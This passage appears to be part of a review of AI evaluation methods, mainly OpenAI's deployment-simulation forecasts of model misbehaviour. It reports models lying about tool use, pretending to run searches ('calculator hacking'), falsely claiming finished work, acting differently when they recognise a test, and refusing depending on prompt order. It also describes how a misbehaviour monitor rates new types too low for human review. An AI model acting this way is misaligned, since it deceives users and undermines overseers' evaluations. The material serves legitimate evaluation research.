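The expected ability came first in none of the five. Kim and colleagues conclude that benchmarks draw on mixtures of abilities and that similar labels can hide different mixtures. The method may instead have failed to isolate the abilities. The labellers confirmed that the questions look right, but the weights that matter for 2,000 multiple-choice questions about spatial layouts may include many that the model needs for any question. Spatial reasoning came first for factual questions, which are unlikely to require it, and this suggests that the method damaged the model generally.

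The scores lack a baseline from setting the same number of random MLP weights to zero, which would show how much damage to expect from any ablation. Kim and colleagues found the largest effects on the programming benchmarks HumanEval and MBPP, and conclude that writing code requires many abilities at once. But a program fails if a single line is wrong, so random damage might lower accuracy on these benchmarks just as much. Kim and colleagues also interpret slight improvements on LogiQA as a sign that irrelevant abilities can interfere. The largest improvement has a score of −0.0098, which on a four-choice test is less than one percentage point and may well be noise.

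Some of the published scores do not match the published accuracies. Removing the weights for contextual recall lowered accuracy on Natural Questions from 17.9% to 12.0%. With chance accuracy taken as zero, the formula gives a score of 0.33, but the results table gives 0.088. For GSM8K, the formula gives 0.049 and the table gives 0.072. Where both figures exist, they rank the abilities within a benchmark in the same order, but comparing scores between benchmarks is unreliable.

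Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis on two other models of similar size and compared the profiles with a similarity measure that runs from 0 to 1. The similarities ranged from 0.53 to 0.89 with a mean of 0.64, and the researchers counted values above 0.5 as agreement. But unrelated profiles would average roughly 0.5 if each ability counted either fully or not at all, and higher if the profiles had intermediate values. Shuffling the ability names in one profile and measuring the similarity again would give a proper baseline. Without one, a mean of 0.64 is little evidence that the three models use the same abilities.

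### Requiring two benchmarks for every category

A category that rests on a single benchmark may reflect only that benchmark's format. In *RepBench*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) built a collection in which every category has at least two independent benchmarks. From 13,427 papers about benchmarks, they extracted the concepts each benchmark was said to measure. After removing duplicates, they grouped the remaining 9,576 concepts into 182 categories. For the 94 categories that suited plain text, they collected 44,387 texts from 337 datasets.

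The collection includes only categories with at least two benchmarks, so having two doesn't mean that a category has passed a test. After the first round, 21 of the 94 categories had only one benchmark, and the researchers searched for a second for each. With at least two benchmarks, a researcher can test a category by learning it from some of them and trying it on one she left out.

To represent a category inside a model, Li and colleagues recorded the activation $h(x)$ at the last token of each text $x$. They averaged these within each benchmark and then across benchmarks:

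$$m=\frac{a_1+a_2+\dots+a_K}{K}.$$

Here $K$ is the number of benchmarks for the category, and $a_k$ is the average of $h(x)$ over the texts from benchmark $k$. Averaging in two steps stops a large benchmark from outweighing a small one.

For the 16 categories with the most benchmarks, they split each category's benchmarks into two sides, averaged each side, and checked whether one side's average was closest to the same category's average on the other side. Random matching would be right 6.25% of the time. Matches were right in 20.6% of cases with one benchmark on each side, 29.0% with two and 33.9% with three, and accuracy rose at each step for all 12 models. Benchmarks in the same category therefore have something in common, and combining them makes it easier to detect, but about two thirds of the matches were still wrong with three on each side.

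Much of the similarity between the benchmarks is in their vocabulary. In a harder version of the test with all 94 categories, matching by the model's activations was right in 12.0% of cases, only slightly more often than matching by a simple count of words and word pairs (10.1%). Random groupings of the same size were right in 1.0%.

Li and colleagues also fitted probes on all but one of a category's benchmarks and tested them on the remaining one, as Heindrich and colleagues did for answerability. The best of four methods averaged an AUC of 0.814, but the results varied widely by category.

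| Category | Benchmarks | Average AUC on the withheld benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 3 | 1.00 |
| Argument and persuasion | 3 | 0.99 |
| Abstract relational reasoning | 5 | 0.89 |
| Causal reasoning | 7 | 0.80 |
| Deception and adversarial robustness | 6 | 0.68 |
| Algorithmic problem solving | 2 | 0.62 |
| Formal deductive reasoning | 2 | 0.57 |
| Abstract rule induction | 2 | 0.51 |

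Summarisation texts are easy to recognise because they are long passages followed by a request for a summary. The score stayed near 1 when the researchers varied the wording of that request, so the exact wording does not explain the high score, but the rest of the format may. Formal deduction and rule induction barely transferred. With only two benchmarks, the probe is trained on one and tested on the other, so a low score could mean that the category is wrong or that one of the benchmarks is a poor example of it. Some of the assignments are loose. One of the texts for formal deductive reasoning is a question about whether Rosalind Franklin's work contributed to genome sequencing, which depends heavily on factual knowledge.

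The categories also overlap. One question about Vietnamese food is the example text for two of them, with scores of 0.83 and 0.61. When Li and colleagues grouped the 94 averages by similarity, the best number of groups was between 4 and 15, depending on the model. These groups hardly matched the 13 families the researchers had sorted the categories into (adjusted Rand index of 0.05 to 0.13).

The probes detect whether a text produces activations similar to those of other texts in its category. They do not show that the model uses one ability to answer the questions, since the activations come from the question alone. A maths problem and a physics problem might produce very different activations even if the model solves both with the same algebra.

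### A test on benchmarks that did not exist before

A researcher who claims that benchmarks for coding agents form a group can test the claim on benchmarks released later. For example, she might fix a group of four existing coding benchmarks and ten others of various kinds, then wait for six new benchmarks, three for coding agents and three for unrelated work such as legal questions. To limit the effect of progress over time, she would use only models released within the same half year, with one row per model.

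For each new benchmark she predicts every model's score twice, once from the model's average over the fourteen old benchmarks alone and once from that average together with its average over the four coding benchmarks. The three unrelated benchmarks serve as a control because an extra predictor can improve almost any prediction, as Zhu's results for the eight other benchmarks show. The claim passes only if adding the coding average reduces the error clearly more for the new coding benchmarks than for the unrelated ones. A reduction of 0.05 for coding and 0.01 for legal questions would support the group, while 0.05 for both would mean that the coding average captures something more general.

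She fits each prediction on models from all developers but one, then tests it on the remaining developer's models. If the group only reflects one company's training priorities, the coding average will stop improving predictions when she leaves that company out of the fit. She names the fitting method in advance and also reports results from a second method, so that readers would see a reversal like the one with decision trees.

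Finally, she needs to know how well anyone could predict these scores. She splits the questions of each new benchmark into two random halves and correlates the models' scores on them. If the halves correlate at only 0.6, the benchmark is too noisy to test the claim, and a failed prediction is better evidence that the benchmark has too few questions than that the group doesn't hold.

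## Testing categories of misbehaviour against real use

Developers also sort their models' misbehaviour into categories, which typically include hateful text, help with violence and false claims about work the model has done. Testers usually measure each category with prompts written for the purpose or chosen because earlier models failed on them. Anyone deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how often it will misbehave in these ways when people use it.

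Prompts chosen for their difficulty are a poor guide to how common each type of misbehaviour is in real use. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies to 16.9% of OpenAI's "challenging prompts" on graphic violence and to none of those on non-violent crime. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues found in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) that the two types of unsafe reply were about equally common in real use, at 13.7 and 11.4 per 100,000 replies.

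A list of misbehaviours can also omit a type altogether, because testers can only write prompts for types they have thought of. In late 2025, GPT-5.1 began using its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search, which OpenAI calls calculator hacking.

A model may also recognise a test and behave differently. Researchers at OpenAI write that this has already influenced the results of behavioural alignment evaluations. The score then describes how the model behaves when it suspects a test, and the tester has changed the evaluation distribution without meaning to.

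### Replaying real conversations

Williams and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, tested a method called deployment simulation, which takes its prompts from actual use. Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 to plan a trip, received a plan, and then asked what it would cost. The researchers keep the conversation up to the question about cost, delete GPT-5.2's answer, and have GPT-5.4 write one instead. The full procedure has five steps:

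1. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and keep each conversation up to and including that message.
2. The new model writes the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to real use.
3. An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the list.
4. The researchers add any new types, fix a grader for each (a prompt that tells another model what to look for), and count how often each type occurs. The counts are the forecast.
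5. After release, they run the same graders on the new model's real replies and compare.

The comparison covers whether the list missed an important type of misbehaviour (taxonomy coverage), whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the predicted rates were to the observed ones.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 20 types of misbehaviour on its list, eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment, and nine mostly concerned deception, such as inventing a tool's output. GPT-5 graded every reply.

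Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind to the outcome, because the researchers simulated the earlier releases in hindsight. They registered a first set of forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After making the simulation more realistic, they registered a second set on April 20, which was after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates.

### How good the forecasts were

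When the real rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases (92%), and the challenging prompts did so in 7 of the same 13 (54%). These cases all involve disallowed content, because OpenAI has challenging prompts for only nine of the types. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where none of the models gave an unsafe reply, so the test could not detect a change. When Williams and colleagues included smaller changes, the simulation was correct in 20 of 27 cases and the challenging prompts in 16.

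The forecasts of actual rates were more uneven. The table shows six of the 20 types, in cases per 100,000 replies.

| Type | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
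| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that lies about tools would triple. But its predicted rate of calculator hacking was 21 times too low. It predicted a large fall from GPT-5.2's real rate, and the rate tripled instead.

Whether a rate will rise or fall is easier to predict than the rate itself, because the two simulated rates being compared share many of the same distortions. For hate, the simulation gave 14.3 for GPT-5.2 and 25.1 for GPT-5.4. Both figures are too low, but the rate did rise in real use.

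Across 60 combinations of misbehaviour type and model release, the forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. But almost any sensible forecast would correlate well, because some types are about a hundred times as common as others in every model. In the published GPT-5.4 figures, the correlation is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's rates.

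The researchers had registered a test against that simple forecast. If the graders flag $K$ of $N$ replies after release, a forecast rate $p$ receives the score

$$-\frac{K\log p+(N-K)\log(1-p)}{N},$$

and lower is better. The simulation scored better than the simple forecast on 11 of the 20 types, but its average was slightly worse (p = 0.66). It did come closer on 8 of the 11 types whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, against 3 of the other 9. However, nobody knows before release which types will change, and a forecast of no change is bound to do badly on types selected because they changed.

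The advantage over challenging prompts is also less certain for rates than for direction. The final analysis gives a p-value of 0.047, but the researchers corrected errors in it after seeing the outcomes and do not call the result confirmatory. The March forecasts, the only ones made before the release, gave a p-value of 0.13.

### Changed conversations or an unfaithful replay

A forecast can fail because people bring different conversations to the new model, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really runs. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues took conversations from GPT-5.4's own users and had GPT-5.4 answer them again. If $r(X\to Y)$ is the simulated rate when model $X$ answers conversations from model $Y$'s users, and $r(X)$ is the real rate, then

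$$\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4)}=\frac{r(5.4\to5.2)}{r(5.4\to5.4)}\times\frac{r(5.4\to5.4)}{r(5.4)}.$$

The first fraction on the right measures the effect of changing the conversations, and the second measures the effect of the test environment. If the first were 2 and the second ½, the errors would cancel and the forecast would look perfect.

The environment was the main source of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the simulated replies with different software from what serves users, a mismatch they have since fixed.

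The change in conversations from one release to the next did fairly little harm. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are closely related, and the researchers warn against expecting the same result when a new model's abilities change what people ask for.

Rates also change while a model is in service. The typical variation between weeks of one deployment was larger than the typical change from one model to the next, although OpenAI's updates to its models' instructions may explain part of the weekly variation. The researchers had sampled conversations from a long period and now think the most recent traffic might give better forecasts.

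### What the list and the graders can miss

An audit of simulated conversations would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but the researchers ran it in hindsight, and the result concerns only one, fairly common behaviour. For GPT-5.4, an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found no new type of misbehaviour. The researchers calculate that this rules out new types that occur in more than roughly one in 35,000 replies, but they assume that the audit notices every type that occurs at least ten times.

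OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report published with that model, describes a test of such an assumption. OpenAI uses a monitor to grade its coding agents' misbehaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. Its researchers took real cases that people had labelled, removed each case's category from the monitor's instructions, and ran the monitor again. It still rated 95% of the severity-3 cases at least 2, but rated fewer than half of them 3. Human reviewers mainly read cases rated 3 or 4, so the monitor would probably detect a new type of misbehaviour but rate it too low to get their attention.

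Testers can also start from users' reactions. OpenAI has had AI judges look for past conversations in which the user's mood worsened, consider whether the model had caused it, and group the cases by theme. This doesn't require a list of types in advance, but it will miss misbehaviour that users don't notice or don't mind.

Using the same graders before and after release also has a drawback. A grader that misses subtle harassment will miss it in both simulated and real replies, so the forecast will still match the outcome. A good match is therefore evidence that the forecast predicts the grader's labels, but not that those labels are correct.

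The system card gives two examples of misleading labels. GPT-5.5 scored 0.868 on challenging prompts about hate, down from GPT-5.4's 0.943, and OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. GPT-5.5 also seemed to fabricate facts more often, but OpenAI suspects that its privacy software caused false positives by removing personal details from the test conversations.

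The forecasts for the 20 types of misbehaviour cover only ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI train on their data. They leave out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from developers who build on the models. Outsiders can't repeat the work because the conversations are private.

The method also misses events rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, according to OpenAI's shorter account, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which recommends using the method alongside adversarial testing.

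### Whether the model can tell

To measure evaluation awareness, Williams and colleagues collected GPT-5.2 transcripts from real conversations, simulated conversations, and existing tests of coding, mathematics, scheming and cheating. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 then judged whether each transcript came from real use or a test.

It classified 98.9% to 100% of the runs on existing tests as tests, but only 5.4% of the real conversations and 5.1% of the simulated ones. Exam-style questions and requests for a file called "solution.py" made the tests recognizable. Many of the real conversations it mistook for tests seemed to come from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

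A model that can identify a test when asked may not reason about whether it is in one unprompted, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for mentions of being in an alignment evaluation. These appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs on alignment tests, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. On all three measures, the rate in simulation was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one.

In this experiment GPT-5.2 continued its own earlier conversations. In a real forecast, a new model continues conversations that an older model began, and it might notice the unfamiliar style. The forecasts for GPT-5.4 are somewhat reassuring, because its reasoning included mentions of being in an evaluation in 2.7 of every 100,000 replies when it continued GPT-5.2's conversations, compared with 2.2 per 100,000 in real use.

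### Agents and public conversations

Replaying is harder when the model acts through tools, because an agent may edit files or send messages, and testers can't let an unreleased model do that on live systems. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave that model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to network services.

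A judge based on GPT-5.4 then saw a real and a simulated ending of each session and tried to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with it. Random guessing would give 50%. A better judge might still find differences.

*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how researchers at the bank Nubank test customer-service agents with artificial tool responses before release. These simulations caught faults such as failed tool calls, and the researchers value them for guiding development rather than for reproducing real use exactly.

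The part of the OpenAI study most useful to outsiders is a test with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish their chats. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with each of three newer models. Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

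The study's graders for deception also read the model's private reasoning, which outsiders can't see. Without that reasoning, the average error on the deception types rose from 2.5 to 3.1, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Whether a disposition survives rewording

Some categories describe a disposition, such as caution, and a tester can check whether the description still holds after changes that shouldn't matter. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) does this for attitudes to risk. A model chooses between a sure payment and a gamble that pays 20 tokens or nothing with equal probability, worth 10 on average. The study varies the sure payment from 5 to 15 tokens, asks 50 times at each amount, and estimates the payment at which the model is indifferent, called its certainty equivalent. A model with a certainty equivalent below 10,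 such as 7, is averse to risk.

They measured two kinds of stability. Sampling stability is the standard deviation of the certainty equivalent when the prompt stays the same. Perturbation stability is the largest difference in the certainty equivalent between versions of the prompt that should be interchangeable. The versions included 37 rewordings and 31 added sentences, such as a remark that a financial adviser will review the answer. Both measures are in tokens, and a lower figure means a steadier model.

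| What varied | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (sampling stability) | 0.312 | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.034 |
| Wording | 0.860 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |
| An added sentence | 0.907 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Order of the two options | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sure payments shown together or separately | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer format | 0.431 | 0 | 0.185 | 0.022 |

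The paper's text calls Opus 5 the more stable model, but by these figures it is the least stable of the four. The rows for wording and added sentences omit the most variable fifth of the versions, so they understate the worst case. The zeros are also hard to interpret because the sure payments are whole tokens. A model that always takes the higher average payoff switches at the same step however the prompt is worded, and a shift of less than one token may not show up.

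The researchers also ran OpenAI models from GPT-4 to GPT-5.6 in up to three sizes. Both spreads mostly shrank with each generation, and larger models were steadier than smaller ones. The full-size models also moved closer to risk neutrality, with certainty equivalents of 7.57 for GPT-4.1, 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6.

Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that both trends arise because newer models increasingly calculate the average payoff and act on it. That calculation gives the same answer however the question is phrased. In support, they found that early models were closer to neutral when prompted to reason or shown all the sure payments at once, which makes the calculation easier.

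A model's consistent choices on one gamble don't establish its general attitude to risk. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral when the gamble was worth \$10 on average, but at \$10 million it accepted a sure payment about 8% below the average payoff. It was also strongly risk-averse when choosing investments for a teachers' pension fund. Even if the \$10 gamble reliably showed the model to be risk-neutral, that label would mislead anyone using it to manage pensions.

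Refusals can be far more sensitive to presentation. In one scenario, the model was asked to choose between rules on how many decisions it could make without human review. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer in 89% of calls when the prompt described the gamble first, and in 1% when it described the sure option first. A tester who used only one order would have reported either a severe problem or almost none.

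### Moving a rubric to human conversations

In *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (May 2026), Huang, Liu and colleagues tested whether a rubric developed on synthetic conversations also works on human ones. They scored models on emotional support, with a language model playing the person in distress. The rubric has nine dimensions, each scored from 1 to 10. GPT-5 scored 2.44 points lower than GPT-4.1 on holding back advice from someone who wants to be heard, although its average across all nine dimensions was only 0.32 lower.

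They then applied the rubric to 74 conversations between people from the public ESConv collection. The scores of four AI judges from different developers had pairwise correlations of 0.62 to 0.85, higher than on the synthetic conversations. But the rubric scores correlated only weakly with ratings by the people who gave the support, at about 0.40, or 0.15 on a measure that handles tied ratings better. The judges may therefore share a view of good support that the people in the conversations do not hold.

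To see whether models rank the same on ESConv conversations as on synthetic ones, the researchers kept the help-seekers' messages from 30 ESConv conversations and had five models write the supporter's replies. Only three of the five had matching scores on synthetic conversations.

| Model | Synthetic conversations | Human messages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.06 | 8.29 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 8.82 | 7.29 |
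| Qwen3.5-397B | 8.34 | 7.83 |

All three models scored lower on the human messages, and the last two swapped places in the ranking, which gives a rank correlation of 0.5. With three models, half of all possible orders would give a correlation at least that high, so the ranking result is nearly uninformative.

Huang and colleagues suggest that real people's messages are harder to answer. Another possible cause is that the person seeking help was replying to a human supporter, so their later messages may not fit the model's replies. Deployment simulation avoids this problem by regenerating only one reply. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 were not among the five models, so the drop in holding back advice has been found only in synthetic conversations.

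### A procedure without production data

Suppose an outside evaluator using hand-written prompts has found that a new model sometimes claims to have finished work it hasn't done. She wants to know whether this happens in ordinary use, and whether it happens more often than with the previous model.

She starts from public conversations. In a companion post, OpenAI calls WildChat "a loose but useful proxy" for private data and asks for newer and broader collections, so she should use the most recent one she can find. She draws openings at random, without favouring those likely to cause trouble, and has both models write the next reply. Including the older model lets her compare two simulated rates, so that distortions in her set-up affect both.

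She then works out how many conversations she needs. If she finds no cases in 100,000 replies, she can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 per 100,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 20 and 30 per 100,000, she needs almost 400,000 conversations for each model.

When real cases are rare, false alarms can outnumber them, as with the feature for refund requests. She therefore has people read every flagged reply without knowing which model wrote it. They also read a random sample of the other replies to estimate how many cases the grader misses.

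To find types of misbehaviour missing from her list, she gives a second grader no list and asks it to report anything that looks wrong. As a positive control, she checks that this grader reports the cases where people have already confirmed a false claim of finished work.

Next she varies details that shouldn't affect the results, such as the order of the instructions or the format of the answer, and draws several replies to each prompt. If the results differ more between two reasonable set-ups than between the two models, she can't say which model is worse. She also mixes the replayed conversations with her hand-written prompts and asks the new model which are tests. If it identifies most of the hand-written prompts as tests but few of the replayed conversations, a difference in the rate of false claims between the two sets may come from the model behaving differently when it identifies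 a prompt as a test.

Rare types call for a lopsided sample and a correction. Suppose 2% of openings ask the model to carry out a long task, and she expects most false claims there. She replays 50,000 of these openings and 50,000 others, and finds 30 cases in the first group and 2 in the second. These are rates of 60 and 4 per 100,000, so her estimate for ordinary use is

$$0.02\times60+0.98\times4\approx5.1\ \text{per 100,000}.$$

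A plain average of the two groups would have given 32.

Finally, she publishes the two models' rates, the grader and her pass mark before the release, and asks the developer to run the same grader on real conversations afterwards and report the counts. If the developer declines, her result supports a conclusion about which model makes more false claims in chats like those in the collection. It does not cover the rate in the developer's own traffic or agents that work through tools, for which there is no dataset like WildChat.
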